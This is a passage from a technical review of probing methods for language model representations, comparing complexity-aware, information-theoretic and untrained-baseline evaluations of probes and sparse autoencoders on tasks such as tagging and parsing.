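Their summary score is the Pareto hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area under a curve. The curve shows, for each level of complexity, the best accuracy among probes no more complex than that. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and there are two optimal probes, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 80%, the other with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 90%. The area is then $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.68$.

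They measured the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix $W$, which is the number of nonzero singular values $\sigma_i$, or by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of those values, $\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$. Adding a multiple of this norm to the training loss produces a matrix with a smaller norm but a somewhat worse fit. For perceptrons, they measured how well a probe could memorise noise. They shuffled the labels among the tokens, trained a probe of the same design, and used its accuracy on those training examples as the complexity. In a variant, they also shuffled the words. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead keeps one label per word type and tests the probe on new sentences.

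Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes and 50 perceptrons with up to five hidden layers for each language, task and representation. When they measured probe complexity by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors, which start random and change as the probe trains, did surprisingly well. On part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both one-hot and fastText vectors gave more accurate probes than multilingual BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues consider it nonsensical to conclude that these vectors encode more linguistic structure than BERT.

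The nuclear norm may be part of the problem. It penalizes the probe's matrix but not the one-hot vectors, which are also trained on the tags. If these vectors grow, a matrix with a small norm can make confident predictions, so the complexity measure misses much of the learning. The fixed random vectors also identify each word uniquely, but their area on English tags is 0.63, compared with 0.85 for one-hot vectors. The problem affects other comparisons too, because doubling every number in a representation halves the matrix norm needed for the same predictions.

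The shuffled-label measure avoids the dependence on scale but is biased against contextual representations such as BERT's. Static vectors such as fastText's are identical for every token of "run", so no probe can memorise different shuffled labels for those tokens, whereas a probe can do so with contextual vectors because they vary from token to token. The same perceptron will therefore tend to count as more complex on BERT than on fastText.

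Pimentel and colleagues mainly criticize the tasks. A lookup table gets 86% of English part-of-speech tags right and 68% of dependency labels, and simple probes did almost as well as complex ones on both. They call such tasks "toyish" and propose full dependency parsing instead, where the probe must find the head of every word in the sentence. Their probe is a parser without the LSTM that would normally process context, so information about context must come from the representation. The table shows areas for English, with complexity measured using shuffled labels.

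| Task | Random vectors | One-hot | fastText | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Dependency labels | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Dependency parsing | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 on tagging to 0.17 on parsing. It also leads on parsing in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where its area is 0.25 and fastText's is 0.27. Apart from Marathi, the results support the view that some differences between representations are visible in parsing but not in tagging.

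The area still depends on the experimenter's choices. The nuclear norm has no maximum, so Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400 for tags and dependency labels. A different limit would change the relative weight of simple and complex probes. They advise against reporting the area without the curve and call measuring complexity "a very open problem".

### Information after a limited number of examples

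Pimentel and Cotterell dispute the need for harder tasks. Part-of-speech tagging looks easy with a whole treebank, but it is hard with a few dozen annotated examples. They therefore define ease of extraction by how little labelled data the probe has been trained on, and place no limit on the probe's complexity.

Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, describes an agent that starts with prior beliefs about the probe's weights and updates them on a dataset $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The agent makes one set of predictions without the vector, $p_\theta(t \mid \mathbf{d}_N)$, and another with it, $p_\theta(t \mid r, \mathbf{d}_N)$. The measure is the difference between their average losses on new examples:

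$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(t \mid \mathbf{d}_N)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(t \mid r, \mathbf{d}_N)\big].$$

The averages use the true frequencies of vectors and labels, whatever the agent believes. Both terms are therefore cross-entropies, which the data-processing inequality does not constrain. The inequality applies to someone who knows the true probability of each label given $R$, and who therefore gains nothing when BERT turns a sentence into vectors. An agent that has seen 100 tagged words does not know those probabilities. It may predict tags better from BERT's vectors than from the raw sentence, in which case BERT has added information for that agent.

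A vector can also make predictions worse. Pimentel and Cotterell give the example of two unrelated variables and an agent whose prior beliefs wrongly link them. Suppose each variable has two equally likely values and the agent, before seeing any data, expects them to match with a probability of two thirds. Its loss in predicting the second variable is one bit without the first and $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13$, or about 1.085 bits, with it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

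As the data grows without limit, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's family of probes includes the true distribution. Otherwise, it approaches the usable information for that family. With a sufficiently flexible probe, trained and untrained injective encoders would therefore reach the same value, and could differ only in how fast they reach it. Bayesian mutual information gives the gain at one point on a learning curve, whereas an online codelength adds up the losses along the same kind of curve.

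Pimentel and Cotterell plotted such curves for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 dataset sizes from one example to the full treebank. For each size, they picked a probe design at random and used it for every representation. On English tags, random word vectors started far behind fastText but came close to it with enough data, as expected, since both kinds of vector identify the same words. ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, yielded the most information in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT and fastText were roughly level.

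With very little data on English dependency labels, the vectors from BERT and related models gave negative information about the labels, while fastText's gave positive information. An agent would have predicted better by ignoring the BERT vectors and using the overall label frequencies. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, caused by the vectors' many dimensions and a prior that only weakly limits the weights.

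The low-data result depends on the prior and may change with a stricter one. Pimentel and Cotterell's agent is also only approximately Bayesian. A full Bayesian agent averages over all plausible weights, which makes its predictions less confident when it has seen few examples. They could not compute that average for a perceptron, so they used the single most probable set of weights. A probe with one set of weights can assign high probability to wrong answers after a handful of examples, so the negative values may be due as much to this approximation as to BERT.

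### The evidence for the best probe

Immer and colleagues do carry out an approximate average over weights, and they use it to choose the probe as well. They think of a representation and a probe together as one model that turns text into labels. The question is then how much the representation improves the model's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find the right solution from limited data. If $P$ specifies a probe's design and the prior over its weights $\theta$, the Bayesian evidence for the observed labels is

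$$p(t_{1:n} \mid r_{1:n}, P) = \int p(t_{1:n} \mid r_{1:n}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta,$$

and the score of the representation is the highest evidence among all the probes considered.

Eight words with two possible tags can be labelled in 256 ways. A flexible probe whose prior spreads evenly over all the labellings has evidence of 1/256, the same as guessing, even though one of its settings fits perfectly. If a representation lets a simple probe produce the correct labelling with a tenth of its settings, the evidence is at least 1/10. The measure thus penalises complexity without a separate term for it.

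The link with description length follows from the rules of probability:

$$-\log_2 p(t_{1:n} \mid r_{1:n}, P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{1:i-1}, r_{1:n}, P).$$

The right-hand side is the length of an online code in which a Bayesian agent updates after every label. The ranking of two representations by evidence can therefore change with the number of examples, as it can with any codelength.

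Immer and colleagues compared representations on 28 tasks and adjusted the strength of each probe's weight decay automatically. For the tasks on words and pairs of words, which covered six languages, they used multilingual BERT, fastText and two kinds of random vector. One kind, which they call word identity, is fixed for each word type. The other is new for every token and so contains no information.

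The vectors drawn anew for each token did worse than word-identity vectors and never beat the pre-trained ones. The best probe for them was always linear, probably because it only predicted the most common label. Neither static nor contextual vectors were better overall. fastText was better for tense and for every word-level property in Turkish, while BERT was better for case in the other languages and for dependency labels in all six. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText benefits in Turkish because it builds its vectors from parts of words, and Turkish words consist of many meaningful parts.

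For the pre-trained vectors, the best probe for words and pairs usually had a hidden layer, which counts against choosing a linear probe by default. But even linear probes could overfit. On German part-of-speech tags with BERT, weak regularisation opened a gap between training and test loss and lowered the evidence. When Immer and colleagues gave each weight of a linear probe for English tags its own penalty, a group of weights shrank to almost zero for every representation.

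Immer and colleagues also tested four tasks on whole sentences or passages. T5, a Transformer trained to turn one text into another, had the highest evidence on these tasks. On two of them, answering yes-or-no questions and recognising entailment, the pre-trained vectors were barely better than random ones, possibly because averaging the token vectors may have lost information the tasks required.

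The integral has no exact solution for neural probes, so Immer and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which finds the best weights and fits a Gaussian around them. The ranking of two representations with similar scores can therefore depend on how good the fit is. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that reducing inductive bias to a single number leaves no way to compare hypotheses about how the bias arises.

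A larger problem is the claim that model evidence deals with random representations that score as well as trained ones. Immer and colleagues write that such results "simply indicate overfitting", and cite Zhang and Bowman among others. But Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM did well on sentences that its probe had never seen, which overfitting cannot explain. Immer and colleagues did not test an untrained encoder, the case that had prompted the objection. They drew their random vectors afresh for each token, so unlike the LSTM's vectors, these carried no information about the sentence. Plain accuracy on new sentences would therefore also have ranked them last.

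## What a good score from an untrained model shows

Researchers largely agree on how untrained encoders score but disagree about what the scores mean. When a probe does almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, the trained network may have learned nothing relevant to the property. The task may instead be so easy that a word and its neighbours are enough to predict the answer, whatever else the network learned. Or training may have changed the vectors in a way that the measure, usually the accuracy of a probe trained on plenty of annotated data, does not detect.

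More than one of these explanations can be true, but their predictions differ. If the network learned nothing relevant, its lead over the untrained network should stay small on harder test items and with less annotated data. If the task is too easy, the lead should grow on items whose labels can't be determined from the word and its neighbours. If the measure is the problem, the lead should grow under a different measure on the same items. For LSTM language models, Zhang and Bowman's results count against the first explanation, because their untrained encoder fell 20 points behind when the probe had 1% of the data.

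### Whether random embeddings yield as much information

This literature is often summarized as showing that random embeddings yield as much information as trained ones. "Random embeddings" may mean random word vectors, a fully untrained encoder, or an untrained encoder over trained word vectors. "As much information" may mean equal mutual information or only equal accuracy. The table compares each kind of random embedding with a trained encoder on part-of-speech tags, using scores from Zhang and Bowman for the first two rows and from Voita and Titov for the last.

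| What is random | Mutual information with the tag | Accuracy of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, with no encoder | Lower, wherever the tag depends on context | Lower (90.2% against 96.9%) |
| Word vectors and encoder | Equal, if both encoders give every input its own vector | Lower (93.8% against 96.9%) |
| Encoder only | Equal, on the same condition | Slightly lower (95.7% against 97.8%) |

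The claim is false for random word vectors, because they contain no information about the rest of the sentence. It is true if the comparison is with trained static vectors, though a probe may still score higher on those.

An untrained encoder does encode linguistic properties in the strict sense that its vectors contain information about them, but this is almost uninformative. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a decoder-only Transformer, trained or not, gives different texts different last vectors with probability one. The last vector therefore contains as much information as the text itself about every property that the text determines, including whether the sentence has an odd number of letters. The presence of this information is not evidence about what the network learned in training.

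No experiment has shown that the representations of trained and untrained models carry equal information. Probes give only lower bounds on mutual information, and two representations can have the same lower bound but different mutual information. Probe accuracy is even weaker evidence of how much information a representation carries.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, state the complaint more carefully, in terms of accuracy. They say that classifiers often score about the same with a random encoder as with a language model. That is a fair description of applied sentence tasks with trained word vectors, on which Wieting and Kiela's best random encoders came within 1.7 points of InferSent on average. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's own figures show that it does not describe wholly untrained encoders well.

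### How much of the neighbourhood a vector contains

If untrained encoders score well because the tasks are easy, that may also be part of why trained encoders score well. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test on pre-trained BERT and ELMo, for words up to three places to the left or right. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained on 43,124 examples, with 8,282 possible answers. The table gives the percentage of words the probe predicted correctly.

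| Vectors | The word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two places away | Three places away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer for each column | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo, lexical layer | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 72.9 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

ELMo's lexical layer has no context, so its accuracy of 11 to 12% shows how often a probe can predict a neighbouring word from the word alone. A probe on BERT's layer 3 correctly predicts the next word five times as often. Kunz and Kuhlmann call these figures conservative because a probe that misses the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, which is nearly as useful for many tasks.

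They infer that a probe might learn to parse or tag from the neighbouring words alone, much as a supervised parser learns from raw sentences. They call this the context-only hypothesis and treat it as a null hypothesis that anyone claiming to have found linguistic structure in a representation should first be able to reject. The usual baselines cannot rule it out because random word vectors, control tasks and context-free layers all leave out the neighbouring words. A trained encoder could therefore beat these baselines just by supplying information about those words.

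An untrained encoder's vectors include information about neighbouring words, which makes it the strongest of these baselines. But Kunz and Kuhlmann object that these vectors differ from the trained ones in more than the linguistic property. The trained encoder might score higher because it compresses the context better or favours the neighbours that matter most. They conclude that claims that representations contain linguistic structure are not well-founded with current models and baselines, but they do not conclude that the structure is absent.

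Zhang and Bowman found that neighbouring words are harder to recover from trained LSTMs than from untrained ones. This answers part of this objection, since the exact identity of the neighbours then can't explain the trained models' lead. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test an untrained BERT or ELMo, so it is unclear whether the same holds for the encoders they studied.

A weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true, in which trained vectors record the kinds of neighbouring words instead of their identities. But an encoder that sorts neighbouring words into kinds has learned something about word classes, which is much of what the tagging studies were designed to detect.

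How testable the hypothesis is also depends on which words count as neighbours. If every word in the sentence does, the hypothesis could hardly be false, because any parser has only the words and their order to work with. It can be tested if neighbours are limited to the two or three words on either side, and Tenney and colleagues' success in labelling distant dependencies from the full ELMo is evidence against that version.

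Kunz and Kuhlmann also suggest another explanation for why lower layers do best on part-of-speech tags and middle layers on syntax, a pattern several groups had found. Some had compared it to the traditional steps of language processing, from tagging to parsing to meaning. In BERT, however, a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, and more distant words from layers 5 and 6. Tags depend mostly on the nearest words and parsing on a wider span, so the pattern might reflect only which words each layer retains. Zhang and Bowman found a similar shift in untrained LSTM stacks, which makes this explanation more plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the pattern in BERT.

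### Scarce data does not always favour the trained layers

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested whether contextual layers have their largest lead over context-free ones when the probe is weak or has few examples, as they should if training makes syntax easier to extract. They found the opposite on dependency labels and dependency edges. With up to 1,024 training examples for labels and 512 for edges, BERT's context-free layer 0 was more accurate than layer 6, the best layer with more data. The two layers scored about the same when the probe had very few hidden units.

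This does not contradict Zhang and Bowman, whose trained encoder had its largest advantage over the untrained one when data was scarce, because BERT's layer 0 consists of trained word vectors. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes on layer 0 quickly learned the simplest relations, such as that between a noun and its article, probably because a word like "the" is easier to recognise there.

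The number of dimensions in a representation can also affect such comparisons. ELMo's lexical layer has 512 dimensions and its first LSTM layer has 1,024. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that the lexical layer scored lower at every amount of data. They then joined each lexical vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, and the doubled vectors beat the LSTM layer with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, doubling made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and the LSTM layer reached 85.7%. One likely reason for the gain with fewer examples is that each training step changes the weights on both copies, so the probe learns faster. A baseline should therefore have as many dimensions as the representation it is compared with, as Wieting and Kiela had recommended for random sentence encoders.

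### Removing the items that memorisation can solve

Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute good scores from untrained models to the test sets. They examined 17 test sets covering ten edge-probing tasks and measured the share of test items that a classifier could answer by remembering the same word, span or pair of spans from training. The share was 97% for part-of-speech tags on the Penn Treebank. They then removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions.

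The table shows BERT's results with an MLP probe. The accuracies on the full test sets are calculated from the accuracies on the remaining items and the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Task | Items removed (%) | Trained, full set → remaining items | Untrained, full set → remaining items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 → 84.3 | 82.9 → 48.8 | 14.2 → 35.5 |
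| Phrase chunks | 89.9 | 94.7 → 84.9 | 74.2 → 50.2 | 20.5 → 34.7 |
| Named entities (CoNLL) | 86.9 | 96.9 → 86.6 | 85.0 → 57.3 | 11.9 → 29.3 |
| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62.2 | 93.1 → 86.9 | 65.2 → 44.1 | 28.0 → 42.7 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 59.8 → 51.1 | 24.8 → 29.2 |
| Dependency edges (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 90.1 → 86.7 | 82.2 → 80.1 | 7.8 → 6.7 |
| Relations between nouns | 3.4 | 65.5 → 65.0 | 26.1 → 26.0 | 39.5 → 39.0 |

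The gap grows on most of these tasks. On tags, with a linear probe, it rises from about 31 to 59 points. This supports the view that easy test items make training's contribution look smaller than it is. Memorised tags are of little use on the roughly 1,600 tagging items that remain, yet the probe on trained BERT still gets 84% of those items right.

However, the filter itself causes some of the growth. Ray Choudhury and Kalra probably removed every test item whose word and tag occur together somewhere in the training data. They describe the removed items as those that occur in training with only one label, but that cannot be quite right, because a lookup table would then tag at least 97% of the test words correctly, and the tables in other studies of English reach about 90%. The remaining items are words that never occur in training and words that occur there only with other tags. A probe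 that only memorizes the tags of words must fail on the second group, so the filter selects the items on which such a probe does worst.

The unfiltered figures also undercut the study's premise, because the untrained encoders were already 12 to 40 points behind on every task in the table except dependency edges. Ray Choudhury and Kalra contrast their clear gaps on filtered data with the similar accuracies in Voita and Titov's experiments, but the baselines differ. Voita and Titov's untrained ELMo kept its trained lexical layer, while the untrained BERT had random word vectors too. Much of the contrast may come from those vectors rather than the filter.

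An untrained Transformer can be a weaker baseline than its input word vectors. With a linear probe, untrained BERT reached only about 66% on the full set of Penn Treebank tags, far below a lookup table. The random layers evidently made it hard for the probe to identify the word after three passes over the training data, as they did for Li and colleagues with GPT-2. If a trained network scores far above such a baseline, that is weak evidence that it learned syntax unless it also beats the lookup table.

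Dependency edges are an exception. After the filter, the probe on untrained BERT still correctly classified 80% of word pairs as linked or not linked, although only about half of the pairs were linked. One possible reason is that BERT adds a vector for each position to its input, which may let a probe estimate how far apart two words are, and close words are more often linked. If so, the filter left this second shortcut in place. The hardest pronoun test is a different kind of exception. With a linear probe, neither trained BERT (48.4%) nor untrained BERT (49.7%) did better than chance, though an MLP probe reached 59.9% on trained BERT.

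Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that description length may be unnecessary on large test sets. In the standard formula, the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe depends on the number of parameters and examples, not on the vectors, so it is the same for both encoders and only the fit to the labels differs. This agrees with the formula given above, but it supports comparing cross-entropies rather than accuracies, since two encoders can have the same accuracy and different cross-entropies.

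### Which properties survive random weights

The experiments suggest, as a rough rule, that a probe on an untrained recurrent network can recover the word itself, its neighbours, some information about position and, if the word vectors are trained, whatever they contain. It should not be able to recover categories of meaning that random word vectors do not reflect, or the result of a computation that takes several steps. Two controls from 2026 concern properties of these last two kinds.

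Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, in recent open-weight models without training a probe. They scored each dimension of the word vectors by how well its sign, positive or negative, separated a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and they counted a concept as detectable if its best dimension reached 0.75.

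| Model | Mean score, trained | Mean score, random weights | Concepts detectable with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input vectors that pass through the random layers. Chance is a simpler explanation, at least for Qwen and Gemma. The best of several thousand dimensions will separate any 50 words to some extent, and random sets of 50 words could reach 0.63 to 0.65 in the main experiment. Mistral has a smaller vocabulary, so fewer of a concept's words may be single tokens. This would make its scores noisier and could explain the eleven detections.

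The collapse is good evidence that these concepts depend on training, but not that they depend on training the layers rather than the word vectors. The models received each word in isolation, and the same method found nearly all the concepts in the trained word vectors before any layer had processed them.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied a property that takes several steps to compute. They trained small looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, to follow a chain of links among 16 nodes. The model receives a starting node, a number of steps and the links in shuffled order, and must output the node reached after that many steps. Linear probes could read the intermediate nodes, in order, from the hidden states, although nobody had trained the model to report them. On an untrained looped model, the same probes' accuracy stayed within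 0.008 of chance (1/16), and Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the trained weights.

The conclusion is probably right, but this control could hardly have given any other result. Sesodia and colleagues initialize the output matrices of attention and the other sublayers in the looped models to zero, so no information moves between positions until training changes those matrices. The probe reads the vector at the space just before the answer. In the untrained model, that vector is identical for every prompt, so the probe could not predict any property of the prompt better than chance. Untrained BERT, by contrast, does move information between positions. A chance score is informative about an architecture only if the untrained network passes information to the position the probe reads.

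Another of their comparisons is more convincing. They trained an ordinary 32-layer Transformer on the same task, without the zeros, at a learning rate too high for it to solve the task. At most the first intermediate node became readable. At a lower rate, the same architecture solved the task, and all the nodes became readable in its last layers. Architecture and exposure to the data are therefore not enough to make the nodes readable.

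### The same test for sparse autoencoders

The question of untrained baselines has since returned for a method that needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions out of a very large set:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each entry of $z$, called a latent, has one direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept in the model. To check thousands of latents, they have a language model describe each one from the text that activates it most, then measure how well the description predicts where else the latent is active. This is called automated interpretability.

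Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model at its original initialisation
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
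- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept
- a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random input vector

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether those were the tokens that activate the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer Transformers. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the vectors similarly well for trained and random models.

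The control explains much of this. It keeps the trained layers but removes any stable connection between a word and its vector, and the scores collapse. The random models keep that connection, so an autoencoder can find latents that respond to a single word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions accurately predict when they respond.

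Heap and colleagues then measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy of its total activation per token in the passages that activate it most. A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and accurate descriptions, but none in the random versions did. Training therefore changed the latents in a way that the average interpretability score did not reflect, so Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. However, entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since their control had the highest entropy and no meaningful latents.

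Earlier work suggests that an untrained model's score depends on the data as well as the measure. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from Transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful concepts in language often coincide with rare words, which random weights preserve, whereas useful concepts in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare. In reply to the Pythia result, Nalagatla and colleagues use their random-weight control to argue that the problem does not extend to features read from signs. Their test is also stricter because a latent category must cover many different words, so a detector of single words would fail.

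In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder but kept the language model trained. They first built artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance in these vectors. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct vectors well without recovering most of the features they were built from.

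The experiment compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds, all on the trained Gemma-2-2B model. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what activates each latent. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the table, the published reconstruction figures are for JumpReLU autoencoders and the rest are for BatchTopK ones, mostly with about 160 latents active at a time.

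| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions (chance 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Predicting a concept from one latent (225 active, chance 0.5) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

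On reconstruction and editing, only the soft-frozen decoder matches fully trained autoencoders, and the completely frozen versions do clearly worse. Korznikov and colleagues' summary, that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, is therefore too broad for these two tests. The soft-frozen decoder's directions are also far from random. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore still learn a great deal despite the restriction.

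The strongest result is for single latents, where completely random directions did as well as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since some of the 73,728 will correlate with almost any concept. But when only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when to activate each random direction. A frozen encoder can't learn this, and it still comes within 0.05 of the full model. That is better evidence that selecting the best latent from a huge set accounts for much of the score.

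All these autoencoders take their input vectors from a trained Gemma model, so their scores cannot show whether the language model learned the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that a new design should have to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin.

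## Whether the form of the probe should be constrained

An untrained baseline can show how much of a probe's score depends on the network's training, but experimenters still have to choose what kind of probe to train. A flexible probe may compute a property itself, while a constrained one may miss a property that the network encodes in another form. Hewitt and Liang preferred linear probes for their selectivity, and Pimentel and colleagues preferred the most accurate probe available. Others choose a probe's form to match their hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

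### A tree in the distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested a hypothesis of this kind about dependency trees, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The accompanying post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food", in which "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it, while "chef" is one link away. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because the pairs at distance one are its links.

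The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that defines a distance between the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances in an annotated corpus. For a new sentence, the experimenter computes the distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. A second probe of the same kind predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of $Bh_i$, and these depths give the links a direction.

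Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones and left the reason open. One possible reason is that squared distances can exactly match the number of links between words in a tree. If each link has a length of one and its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem two words $k$ links apart have a squared distance of $k$. Plain distances can't do this even for a word with three dependents, since any two of the dependents would have to lie on directly opposite sides of it.

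They trained the probe on the Penn Treebank and measured the percentage of links it got right, ignoring direction and labels. This score is usually called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Representation | Links correct (UUAS, %) | Distance correlation | Root of the sentence found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
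| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's lexical layer | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of the lexical vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM over ELMo's trained lexical vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

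Hewitt and Manning conclude that their probe cannot simply "learn to parse" from any informative representation, and write that suitable transformations exist for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines. The scores support only a difference of degree. The untrained LSTM closes two fifths of the gap between a simple chain of words and ELMo's first layer in correct links, and three fifths in distance correlation. Its trees were mostly the chain with a few simple changes, so the 17 points in links that still separate it from ELMo's first layer are good evidence that training ELMo made the trees easier to recover. Hewitt and Manning give no untrained counterpart for BERT.

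*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) says that a probe should score low on vectors without context and high on vectors with it, which is one possible test of whether the probe is constrained enough. The structural probe passes, scoring 26.8% on ELMo's lexical layer and 82.5% on BERT-large. But an experimenter who picks a probe because it scores high on contextual vectors can't then use that score to test whether those vectors encode syntax. The criterion also doesn't specify how a probe should score on the untrained LSTM's vectors, which have context too.

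A linear probe can also have many weights. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, an unrestricted $B$ has over a million. Hewitt and Manning limited the rank of $B$, and accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, so the trees occupy a small part of the space. They found it curious that all three models needed about the same rank. The trees themselves may be part of the reason, because matching the distances in a sentence of $n$ words exactly takes $n-1$ dimensions, whatever the model.

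Reviewers of Hewitt and Manning's paper pointed out that one could probe directly for the word that each word depends on. Hewitt and Manning agreed that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe, but replied that they were testing an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the distances between all pairs of words are a global property of the space. On this view, the constraint on the probe is part of the claim, and a low score would be evidence only against that particular form of encoding. According to the accompanying post, such a study can't establish whether a model has learned a phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it in a way the probe can extract.

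### The same matrix trained as a parser

Constraining a probe's form still leaves the choice of how to train it. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the distance function $d_B$, with the same matrix of weights, and replaced the training objective with one from a standard dependency parser, the structured perceptron. For a sentence with the correct tree $t$, the loss is

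$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(h_i,h_j) \;-\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(h_i,h_j),$$

where $t'$ ranges over all possible trees. The loss is zero when no tree has a smaller total distance than the correct one.

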